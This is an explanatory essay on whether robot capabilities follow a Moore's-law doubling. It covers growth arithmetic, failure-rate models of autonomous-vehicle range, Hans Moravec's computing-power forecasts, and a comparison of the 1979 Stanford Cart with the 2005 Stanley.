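# Moore's-law extrapolation for robots, and the measured range of autonomous vehicles

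## What Moore's law says and how a robot's range is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. People now also use the term loosely for any steady doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys. Because robots run on computers, some roboticists have hoped, and a few have claimed, that robots' abilities grow in a similar way. The best-known numerical case comes from *Robotics*, a 2008 lecture by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. He compared a machine that covered 20 metres in six hours in 1979 with one that covered 200 kilometres in six hours in 2005, and concluded that the distance had doubled every two years. Judging such a claim requires some arithmetic about growth and a careful definition of how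 far a robot can go.

### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's original claim was about cost and was narrower than the slogan. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that a chip with more components spreads its cost over more of them. But the share of chips that work falls as they get more complicated, which raises the cost per component again. At any date, then, some number of components per chip makes each one cheapest. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would give 65,000 components in 1975. He based this trend on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

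The forecast was about right. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause. Annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 amounts to a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought the cleverness was nearly used up, with perhaps a factor of four still to come, while the other two sources would continue as before. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, whereas extending the line on his 1975 chart would have predicted continued annual doubling. The two-year doubling is the version people quote today.

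The Caltech professor Carver Mead gave the law its name. The Computer History Museum calls the prediction self-fulfilling, because chip makers told their engineers to keep up with it. The name then spread from transistors to computing in general. Farmer and Lafond (2015) explain in *How predictable is technological progress?* that smaller transistors also run faster, use less power and cost less per unit of computation, so people began to speak of computing speed doubling every 18 months. The version that matters most to robot builders is price-performance, the measured performance that one unit of money buys. Brooks estimated from data for 1950 to 2000 that instructions per second per dollar grew by a factor of 1.45 a year.

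### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at y₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

Turned round, this gives the doubling time from any two measurements:

T = elapsed time ÷ log₂(growth factor)

If a robot travels 3 miles one year and 48 miles eight years later, its range has grown by a factor of 16, or four doublings, so the doubling time T is two years. Moore's factor of 65,000 over 16 years is almost exactly 16 doublings, so T is one year. Brooks's growth factor of 1.45 a year gives a T of 1.87 years (his slide has 1.88 because of rounding).

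Taking base-2 logarithms of the first formula gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. A quantity that doubles steadily rises by one such step every T years. An order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, is about 3.3 steps.

The formula gives a doubling time for any two points, regardless of what happened between them. If the robot in the example had reached 40 miles in its second year and then crept up to 48, T would still be two years. The cost of reaching orbit also changed unevenly, plunging during the race to the Moon and then barely moving until the early 1990s. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) puts the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit at $87,023 in 1960 and $3,868 in 2025. Those two figures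 alone imply a halving every 14 or 15 years, but the paper's fit to all the years has the cost falling by 2.9% a year, a halving about every 24 years.

More points help, and Farmer and Lafond worked out by how much. They took cost records for 53 technologies, pretended to stand at some past date, and forecast the years that followed. If a forecaster fits the trend to m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error (on the logarithmic scale, in units of the technology's own year-to-year noise) is

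(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

A ten-year forecast based on 30 yearly changes typically misses by about four times the usual year-to-year variation, and one based on five changes misses by nearly eight times. The formula can't be used with three or fewer changes, which rules out a comparison of two dates, since that provides only one change and not a yearly one.

Their records also indicate how common a two-year doubling is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Many of the rest improved exponentially, but slowly. At the estimated rates, only five of the 66 halved in cost within two years: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The next fastest, polyester fibre, took nearly six years, and the electric cooker took about 35. Exponential improvement in a robot would therefore not be unusual, but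 a doubling every two years would be rare.

### Wright's law and the S-curve

Moore's law has the date on the horizontal axis. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright, studying the cost of building airplanes, used cumulative production instead. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts that Wright had a fixed design in mind and attributed the savings to workers gaining experience, using material better and getting better tools. Cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, so each doubling of x cuts the cost by a share 1 − 2^(−w). For rocket launches, Terzi and Nicoli found w to be about 0.34, a cut of 21.2% for each doubling of the total payload launched.

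Under Moore's law, progress depends on the date and would continue even if production stopped, whereas under Wright's law it depends on cumulative production and would stop too. The two can rarely be distinguished in data because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, as Moore's law predicts. The economist Devendra Sahal made this point long ago, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues confirmed it for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's. The two laws' forecast errors also tend to be similar in size and direction, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*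 (2017). A robot fleet's mileage, budget and age usually rise together, so an apparent trend over time may instead depend on miles driven or money spent, in which case it would stall if they did.

An S-curve is growth that looks exponential early on, then slows and levels off at a limit. The standard example is the logistic curve, in which the rate of growth is

k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When y is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.99 and the curve is practically exponential. The proportional growth rate falls to 90% of its initial value when y reaches 10% of the ceiling, and to half when y reaches 50%. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even perfect data from before that point contain no information about where the ceiling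 lies.

Fitting an S-curve is not a safe way to forecast a limit. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to place the bend close to the date of the fit, whenever that is, and give very uncertain estimates of the final level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some forecasters think no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint can be trusted. A trend that is straight on a logarithmic chart may therefore still have a limit, but knowing that a limit exists is not enough to predict when growth will reach it.

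### Range, and the event that ends it

The curve's vertical axis also needs defining, because "how far a robot can go" has several meanings. Here a vehicle's range is the distance it drives by itself before a stated event ends the run, so a figure for range means little unless the event is named. Brad Templeton, a self-driving-car consultant, gave rough figures for human drivers in America in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019): a minor ding about every 100,000 miles, an accident reported to the police every 500,000, an injury accident every 1.5 million and a death every 80 million. The range of human drivers therefore differs by a factor of 800 depending on whether the event is a minor ding or a death.

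Brooks's comparison uses a different measure, distance covered in a fixed time, which depends on both reliability and speed. In six hours, a robot that never fails covers six kilometres at one kilometre an hour and 600 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour. Once a robot can run for the whole period without failing, greater reliability cannot increase the distance. Another popular measure is the longest run ever made, which tends to increase with the number of attempts even if the robot does not improve.

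Developers who test on public roads more often report the mean distance between disengagements, which is total miles divided by the number of disengagements. As of January 2025, the California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detects a failure or when safe operation requires the test driver to take over at once. The second case involves human judgement, and Templeton notes that companies train their safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so in many disengagements nothing would have gone wrong. He also notes that different teams report different things. Miles between crashes avoids many of these problems and is closer to what a passenger cares about, but crashes are so rare that a small fleet may drive for years without producing a usable number.

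A run can also end without a failure, because the car reached the finish line or the working day was over. Such a run gives only a lower bound on the range, so treating its end as a failure understates how far the vehicle could have gone.

### The constant failure rate

To get from an average to the odds of completing a particular trip, one needs a model of when failures happen. The simplest assumes that failure is equally likely on every mile. Let r be the mean range. Over a short stretch of length s the chance of failure is s/r, so the chance of getting through is 1 − s/r. A trip of length d contains d/s such stretches, and the vehicle has to survive them all, which has probability (1 − s/r)^(d/s). As the stretches shrink, this approaches

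S(d) = exp(−d/r)

Setting S(d) to one half gives d = r × ln 2, or about 0.69 r. Half of all runs fail before they reach 69% of the mean range, because a minority of very long runs pulls the mean up. For a vehicle with a mean range of 100 miles:

| Trip length | Chance of finishing without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 mile | 99% |
| 10 miles | 90% |
| 22 miles | 80% |
| 69 miles | 50% |
| 100 miles | 37% |
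| 200 miles | 14% |
| 300 miles | 5% |

A vehicle with a mean range of 100 miles therefore fails to complete a 100-mile trip nearly two times in three, and it is 99% reliable only on trips of up to one mile. The table can also be used to test a claimed range. If a car drives 300 miles without a failure, a mean range of 100 miles or less is hard to believe, because a car with that range would get that far at most one time in twenty. The table also shows how much a record can grow without any improvement in the vehicle. If the mean range stays at 100 miles, the longest run will average 293 miles after ten attempts and 519 miles after a hundred.

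Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to the time horizons of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, just as 22 miles is about a third of 69.

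Ord concluded in 2026 that AI agents' failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, rather than staying constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would create the same appearance even if the rate never changed within any one task. The same could happen on roads. For example, a car might have a constant failure rate on each type of road, with half its runs in a city, where its mean range is 20 miles, and half on a motorway, where its mean range is 180. The overall mean is 100 miles, but half the runs fail within 35 miles and 9% get past 300, whereas a single constant rate with the same mean would give 5%. The overall failure rate falls with distance because more of the city runs have ended, not because the car becomes safer as it drives. Figures pooled from changing mixtures of roads could be misleading in the same way.

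In this model, the shape of the curve depends on the choice of measure. Suppose the mean range doubles steadily, from 25 miles to 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. On a logarithmic chart, that is a straight line. Over the same period, the chance of finishing a 100-mile route rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%, which is an S-curve. The same car can therefore be described as improving exponentially or as levelling off.

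None of this explains why the range would double. Brooks listed three ways an exponential can come about. Improvement can be proportional to the number of people who have already adopted the technology, a published law can give everyone a target and a date for reaching it, or a technology can benefit from exponential improvement in something others develop. Robots clearly benefit in this third way from processors and memory. But if each doubling of computing power added, say, ten miles to a vehicle's range, the range would grow only linearly while the chips improved exponentially. Anyone proposing a Moore's law for robots therefore has to establish which robotic quantity, if any, doubles at a steady rate, and why it should.

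## Hans Moravec's forecast from computer power to robot intelligence

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the fullest argument that robots should improve along with their processors. As a student, he had programmed the 1979 robot in Brooks's comparison, and he published versions of his argument from 1984 to 2008. He argued that computing power gets cheaper exponentially and that any animal's brain does roughly the work of some number of computer instructions per second. Once an affordable computer could run that many, robots about as capable as the animal should follow. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a small piece of work such as adding two ten-digit numbers.

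His evidence for the link was an odd stretch of history. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pointed out that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. AI laboratories had started out with the largest machines of the day. As money tightened, they took each improvement as a cheaper computer, not a faster one, and their robots improved little. After 1990 the computers could hardly get cheaper, so their power grew instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Robots then began to find their way down corridors and along motorways. Moravec summarised what robot vision could do at each level:

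| Computing power | What robot vision can do with it |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the surroundings coarsely in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row was partly an extrapolation. The demonstrations behind it took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and a computer a thousand times faster would take under four seconds. The thresholds are also loose. For example, Moravec wrote in his 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* that a vehicle had steered itself most of the way across America in 1995 using a 25-MIPS laptop.

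Even taken at face value, the table shows robots gaining visual skills at a steady rate rather than any robotic quantity doubling. Each row needs ten times the computing of the row above, so if computing doubles every year, robots gain one new skill every 3.3 years.

The computer also had to be cheap. Moravec (2003) noted in *Robots, After All* that a computer in a mobile robot replaces, at best, a human driver, whose work is worth perhaps $10 an hour. Supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

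### From the retina to the brain

To put a number on an animal, Moravec needed a piece of nervous system whose work he could compare with a program's. He chose the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because it contains well-understood circuits that detect edges and motion, and he had spent years writing robot vision programs that did the same. The calculation goes like this:

1. The retina reports on about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
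2. A well-written program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection (a few hundred, in the 2003 version). At 100 each, matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The retina's processing circuits weigh about 0.02 grams, so a gram of nervous tissue is worth 1,000 ÷ 0.02 = 50,000 MIPS.
4. A human brain weighs 1,500 grams, which comes to 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this to 100 million.

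The weak point of the forecast is its assumption that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina, which Moravec called "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". He offered one check, from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS of computing power, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he hadn't measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check adds little support.

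Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that the retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Scaled by number of neurons instead of mass, a brain equals 1,000 to 10,000 retinas, or 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded from this that Moravec's figure was too small, but the new estimate is actually lower than Moravec's. Sandberg also tried counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that mass is the better guide, because evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same resources. He accepted that the retina might be untypical, in either direction.

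These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but because computing power grows exponentially, even large errors move the forecast by relatively few years. An error by a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which moves the forecast by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year, and by about 13 years if it doubles every two.

### A date for each animal

Moravec next asked when about $1,000 would buy each level of computing. He estimated that the power available at a given price had doubled every two years until 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. A good desktop computer had about 1,000 MIPS in 1999, so the human figure of 100 million MIPS was 16.6 doublings away. Computers would reach it in 2016 if power doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and in 2032 if it doubled every two years. In his 1998 paper, he expected home computers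 to reach that level before 2030.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) illustrated each level of computing power with a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in someone's kitchen. A robot with a reptile's computing power follows its program rigidly, so the owner has to find it somewhere else to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix. One at the level of a small mammal learns from the repeated knocks to use its other hand. A robot at the monkey level rehearses the job in simulation and then does it correctly in the kitchen, and one at the human level can also reason about what it is doing.

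Moravec's numbers and dates changed from one text to the next. The last row of the table below comes from Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an updated version of the 1999 article.

| Text | Reptile | Small mammal | Monkey | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1,000 MIPS, 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 10 million MIPS, 2030–2040 |
| 1999 | 5,000 MIPS, by 2010 | 100,000 MIPS | 5 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS, by 2040 |
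| 2003 | 10,000 MIPS, by 2020 | 300,000 MIPS, about 2033 | 10 million MIPS, about 2043 | 300 million MIPS, by about 2053 |
| 2008 | 20,000 MIPS, by 2010 | 100,000 MIPS | 5 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS, by 2040 |

Moravec's earlier forecast, in *Mobile Robots* (1984), was bolder. He estimated that the human brain had about a million times the power of a medium-sized computer of the day, or roughly 1 million MIPS, and expected human equivalence in twenty years. His estimate for the brain rose tenfold by 1991 and tenfold again by 1998. Some of this increase is ordinary refinement. For instance, the 1991 and 1998 texts treat the retina the same way and differ only in how many retinas they equate to a brain.

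Moravec's change to his guppy estimate is harder to excuse. In 1999 he wrote that a guppy's brainpower, about 1,000 MIPS, would be enough to guide robots reliably through unfamiliar places. In the 2008 version he still considered a guppy's brainpower enough, but put it at 10,000 MIPS. Desktop computers had gone from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS in the meantime, so the hardware had met his original threshold, but robots had not appeared on the promised scale.

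Moravec also drew support from evolution. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he argued that his proposed path "demands no great theories or insights", because natural selection produced intelligence through small steps and engineers can do the same. In *Robots*, a set of slides, he estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years, while robot controllers double in power every year or two, some ten million times faster. In the same slides, he compared the Stanford Cart of 1980 to a slug and the robots of 2000, which could build three-dimensional maps, to a guppy. He projected robots comparable to a frog for 2015, a lizard for 2020 and the larger mammals for 2030.

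This parallel is weaker than it looks. Any two exponentials can be made to line up by stretching the time axis, and Moravec said that he matched computer bits to neurons arbitrarily. He chose the animals mainly by computing power and compared their behaviour only by eye, so a robot with a guppy's MIPS might not be able to do what a guppy does.

### Robot computers in 2025 and 2026

The hardware for Moravec's reptile stage arrived on time. The 2008 article mentions a $1,099 laptop with 10,000 MIPS and high-end desktops with 50,000, which covers every figure he gave for a lizard. Robots with the predicted abilities had not arrived by 2010, or even by 2020.

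How the computers in robots of 2025 and 2026 compare with Moravec's figures depends on what counts as an instruction. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids and other robots, went on sale in August 2025 at $3,499 for a developer's kit. It has 14 general-purpose processor cores running at up to 2.6 billion cycles a second. If each core completes two to four instructions per cycle, a reasonable guess, the total is 73,000 to 146,000 MIPS, about the level of Moravec's mouse. Thor also has a graphics processor, which Nvidia rates at 2,070 trillion operations a second. Counting each of those operations as an instruction gives about 2 billion MIPS, equal to twenty human brains by Moravec's estimate.

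Neither number is really in Moravec's unit. Nvidia's figure refers to arithmetic on four-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, whereas a ten-digit number needs 34 bits. The figure also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. But the neural networks that modern robots use for vision rely largely on low-precision arithmetic, so leaving out the graphics processor would omit most of the perceptual work.

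The choice of unit also determines whether Moravec's trend held up. In the 17 years between the 2008 laptop and Thor, computing power grew about tenfold as measured by the processor cores, doubling roughly every five years. Measured by the graphics processor, it grew about 200,000-fold, doubling about once a year, as he expected.

Robots of this period can walk and run on two legs, and in demonstrations they fold laundry and clear tables. Moravec's forecast of a vacuum cleaner that maps the home, recharges itself and empties its own dust container has come true, and robots also mow lawns. But Moravec expected his lizard-level robot to be a single machine that could run programs for almost any simple chore, and no company is known to sell one that does this dependably. When the robot maker 1X opened orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered to have an employee steer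 the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

Moravec wrote in 1999 and again in 2008 that if his assumption was wrong, robots would still lack some animal or human skills even after their computers matched the whole brain. On the generous count, robots have passed that point and still lack many such skills. On the strict count, they have about a thousandth of a human brain's power, so the human test is still a long way off, but they have far more than a lizard's. His defenders could answer that chores, which lizards don't do, need more computing than he assumed. That would preserve his principle but remove the basis for his dates.

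### Whether computing sets the pace

The forecast holds only if a lack of computing power is the main limit on what robots can do. If the main limit is something else, better chips will make robots cheaper but not much more capable.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if computer power drives progress, we shouldn't dismiss most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would achieve human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation became powerful enough. For the same money, 500 researchers with twice the computing power each could do it in year 19, 125 in year 17 and ten in year 14. But he didn't believe the last figure, because ten people could not do enough trial and error. That makes researchers' experiments a second input to progress, and nobody expects those to double every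 year. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for the rate of progress given both the computers and the people, which the exchange doesn't provide.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved with computer speed, but researchers had long regarded those fields as limited by computing. Many researchers had gone into other fields, which they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. Moravec granted that intelligence would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" and that other bottlenecks would appear if computing suddenly became abundant, but he still thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time.

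J. Storrs Hall, a futurist, looked into the question around 2010 at Willow Garage, a Californian laboratory that built robots and gave away the software for them. His account for the Foresight Institute describes "mixed signals". Software was clearly the bottleneck. One person told him that the staff never discussed whether to hire somebody or put a bigger computer on the robot, because extra talent was so obviously more valuable. But Hall also heard about a program for vision and distance measurement that took 13 seconds per frame on a standard processor and handled 60 frames a second on a graphics processor, a speed-up of 780 times. The faster version detected no more detail and recognised no more objects, but its speed went from much slower than a person's to somewhat faster.

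Hall's two observations are compatible. The graphics processor could provide nearly ten doublings in speed at once only because somebody had already written a program worth speeding up. Once a robot sees as fast as events happen around it, more speed is of little use until somebody writes a program that uses it to do something new.

Hall thought better algorithms had contributed as much as better hardware in many fields, and Moravec's career supports this view. In 1992 Moravec found ways to build three-dimensional maps with a hundredth of the computation, a gain equivalent to almost seven years of annual doubling in computer power. Even in the decades when, by his account, computing power did not increase, his laboratory built the robot Neptune, which crossed a cluttered room in under an hour, five times as fast as the Cart. The choice of sensor also mattered. Neptune could navigate by sonar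 with about a tenth of the computation that cameras required, though less precisely.

Motors and batteries may also limit robots, and Moore's law applies to neither. Moravec complained in 1991 that mobile robots weighed hundreds of pounds, about a third of it batteries, and that legs used too much power. By 1999 he had decided that the body was not the obstacle, because industrial arms adequate for manual work already existed. Hall went further and thought engineers in 1900 could have built a human-sized, steam-powered robot, except for its sensing and control. Robot bodies have since become cheaper, but both men may have dismissed the problem of the body too quickly, because an arm that repeats one motion on a production line needs much less dexterity and sense of touch than an arm in a kitchen.

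Moravec's conversion from MIPS to animals also doesn't predict how long a robot will run between failures. He knew from trying to sell robots that customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but would forgive a failure in one that had lasted six months. Robots with only 10 MIPS had run for years without a fault on prearranged routes, because their developers fixed the most frequent failure, then the next most frequent, and so on. Robots with 100 MIPS had ten times the computing power, but they had the harder job of making their own maps and lasted only days before getting lost.

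If the missing ingredient is an idea, progress might not be smooth. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* contrasts AI that arrives gradually, as Moore's law allows, with a "secret sauce" that somebody discovers when computing is already plentiful. In the second case, robots would improve suddenly, and we could infer little from the date about how fast chips had been improving.

Moravec's best reply is that perception did improve once computing became cheap, and that cheap computing made different algorithms worth trying. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best vision programs were hand-crafted to waste no computation. Above 100 MIPS, programs could weigh many hypotheses using more parameters than a programmer could set by hand, so learning worked better. Programs that read printed text made this change as computers went from 10 to 100 MIPS. His own mapping method is another example.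 It divides the surroundings into a grid and accumulates evidence from noisy sensors about whether each cell is empty or occupied. Hall credited it with replacing efficient but brittle navigation programs with robust ones that relied on brute force, and expected the same change in nearly everything a robot does.

Faster hardware did help an older algorithm succeed in computer vision. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on two gaming graphics cards and beat every rival in a major image-recognition contest. Neural networks of that type dated from the 1980s, but computers had been too slow to train large ones. This is good evidence for Moravec, but the network also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and robots have no comparable stock of recorded manual work.

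## The Stanford Cart and Stanley, 1979 to 2005

Moravec reasoned from computers to robots, while Brooks compared two robots directly, on one slide of a lecture for the 40th anniversary of LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. In 1979 the Stanford Cart covered 20 metres in six hours. In 2005 Stanley, a converted Volkswagen also from the Stanford AI Lab, covered 200 kilometres in six hours and won the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. As a student, Brooks had helped Moravec with the Cart for two years, and Moravec (1980) wrote in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* that his doctorate might have taken ten years without Brooks.

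The arithmetic behind "doubles every 2 years" takes three lines:

Growth factor: 200,000 m ÷ 20 m = 10,000

Doublings: log₂ 10,000 = 13.3

Doubling time: 26 years ÷ 13.3 = 1.96 years

Brooks rounded his inputs, but this hardly changes the doubling time. The Cart took about five hours to cover a 20-metre course. Stanley's course was 132 miles (212 kilometres) long, according to Stanford Magazine's *Stanford's Robotic History* (2014), and its official time was 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. At those speeds, the Cart would cover 24 metres in six hours and Stanley 185 kilometres. The growth factor drops to 7,700, or 12.9 doublings, and the doubling time becomes 2.01 years. Even if the gain were overstated tenfold, the doubling time would only rise from 2.0 to 2.6 years. The two endpoints are therefore reliable enough, but it is less clear that the two machines were doing the same thing,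 or that anything doubled steadily between 1979 and 2005.

### How the Cart found its way

According to *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012), a graduate student named James Adams built the Cart in 1960 and 1961 to test whether someone on Earth could steer a vehicle on the Moon by television. By 1979 it was an electric platform about the size of a card table, and its only sensor was a television camera. A mainframe elsewhere in the laboratory received the pictures by radio and sent commands back to the motors.

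Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, describes the cycle that his program repeated about once a metre:

1. The camera slid sideways along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart.
2. In the middle picture, the program picked out about 30 small patches with strong contrast in several directions, such as corners. Plain surfaces and straight edges were no use, because one part of them looks like the next.
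3. The program searched for each patch in the other eight pictures, first in coarse, shrunken copies and then in finer ones. Near objects shift more from picture to picture than distant ones, so the shift gives the distance.
4. Nine pictures make 36 pairs, and each pair gave its own estimate of the distance. Wrong matches scattered while right ones piled up on the same value, so two or three right matches out of eight were usually enough.
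5. The program compared the patches with those from the previous stop, discarded any whose positions disagreed with the rest, and worked out from the others how far the Cart had really moved.
6. It drew a circle on its floor plan around everything the Cart might hit, found a short path between the circles, and drove about a metre along it.

Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes. In a 15-minute cycle, getting the pictures into the computer took about five minutes, because the equipment was so unreliable that the program had to take 30 raw images to make one good picture. Finding and matching patches took about another five, and mapping, planning and drawing diagrams of the program's reasoning took the rest.

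Moravec recorded five runs. In the first, the Cart steered around a chair and two cardboard obstacles before it reached a cluttered wall after about 16 metres. In the second, the program tried to steer the Cart through a gap barely wide enough for it, and Moravec had to stop because the battery was running down and the mainframe was getting busy. Two other indoor attempts ended early because the program never detected a white cardboard tree. The fifth run was outdoors. The program lost track of the Cart's position, Moravec restarted it, and the Cart hit a cardboard obstacle, which he moved out of the way so the run could continue.

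Carnegie Mellon University's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)* reports one navigational confusion about every 20 metres. At a constant failure rate, the Cart should have finished a 20-metre course 37% of the time, and two of the five recorded runs had no serious error. Five runs can't confirm a rate, but 20 metres is a reasonable figure for both the Cart's mean range and the length of its course.

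Slowness caused some of the failures. Outdoors, shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the program treated their edges as fixed objects. But Moravec traced most of the position errors to what he called a trivial bug. The program predicted the result of each move but did not use the prediction when it discarded bad matches. When he fixed the bug and reran the program on the pictures from the outdoor run, nearly all the position errors disappeared.

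### How Stanley drove

DARPA had told the entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could complete the course, so Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues treated the race as a software problem (*Stanley*, 2006). Their car, Stanley, was a Volkswagen Touareg with protective plates and electronic control of the throttle, brakes and steering. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 GPS waypoints, which gave the width of the permitted corridor (3 to 30 metres) and a speed limit for each stretch. The file set the route, so Stanley's task was to find the drivable part of the corridor and a safe speed.

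Five laser rangefinders on the roof scanned the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres. At first, the software classified 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles, because an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make a flat road look like a wall.

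The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two laser readings, so they set the software to require stronger evidence of an obstacle when the readings were further apart. To tune the software, a person drove the car over clear ground. A learning program then adjusted the settings on the assumption that the ground under the wheels was drivable and that strips to either side were not. The share of good road wrongly marked as obstacles fell to 0.002%.

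The lasers' range was enough for about 25 miles an hour, but the team expected to need 35, so it used a colour camera to extend the range. The software learned the colour of ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for the same colour up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt from tarmac to grass in under a second. The camera did not affect steering. If it found no clear path for the next 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, which might have lost it the race.

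Ten times a second, a planning program compared small shifts to the left and right of the supplied route. It was designed to favor the middle of the road, since rocks, bushes and fence posts mostly lie along the edges. Another program slowed the car after a jolt and then let it speed up gradually, with settings derived from a human driver. Three of the six computers in the boot drove the car, one recorded data and two were idle.

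During the winning run, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, mostly early on, which put phantom obstacles on the map. Stanley swerved noticeably in four of those cases and once drove briefly along the roadside bank of earth, which happened to be drivable.

### What differed besides progress

| | The Cart, 1979 | Stanley, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Cluttered rooms and one outdoor course | Desert roads and mountain passes, without traffic |
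| Route | A destination | Waypoints, a corridor and speed limits |
| Finding its own position | From successive pictures | From GPS, motion sensors and the wheels |
| Measuring distance | One sliding camera | Five lasers, with a camera for longer range |
| Vehicle | Laboratory platform that followed commands to within about 20% | Production off-road car |
| People and money | A doctoral student with helpers, on public research grants | A team whose paper has 30 authors, with corporate sponsors |
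| Purpose | Research on computer vision | Winning $2 million |

Some of these differences made Stanley's task harder and others made it easier. Mistakes have worse consequences on mountain roads than in a room full of chairs, but Stanley had a marked corridor, while the Cart had to find its own way around. Thrun and colleagues list their sponsors, including Volkswagen and a venture-capital firm, but not their total budget, so the gain per dollar is unknown.

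The change of sensor matters most. Most of the Cart's computation went into working out distances from flat pictures, whereas Stanley's lasers measured them directly. Stanley's team tried a stereo camera but left it out because it added little to the lasers. Moravec's thesis mentions that two other Californian laboratories had already fitted laser rangefinders to robots, but he chose to do without them because he wanted "less hardware and more computation". Some of the gain between 1979 and 2005 therefore came from adopting a kind of sensor already used on robots in 1979.

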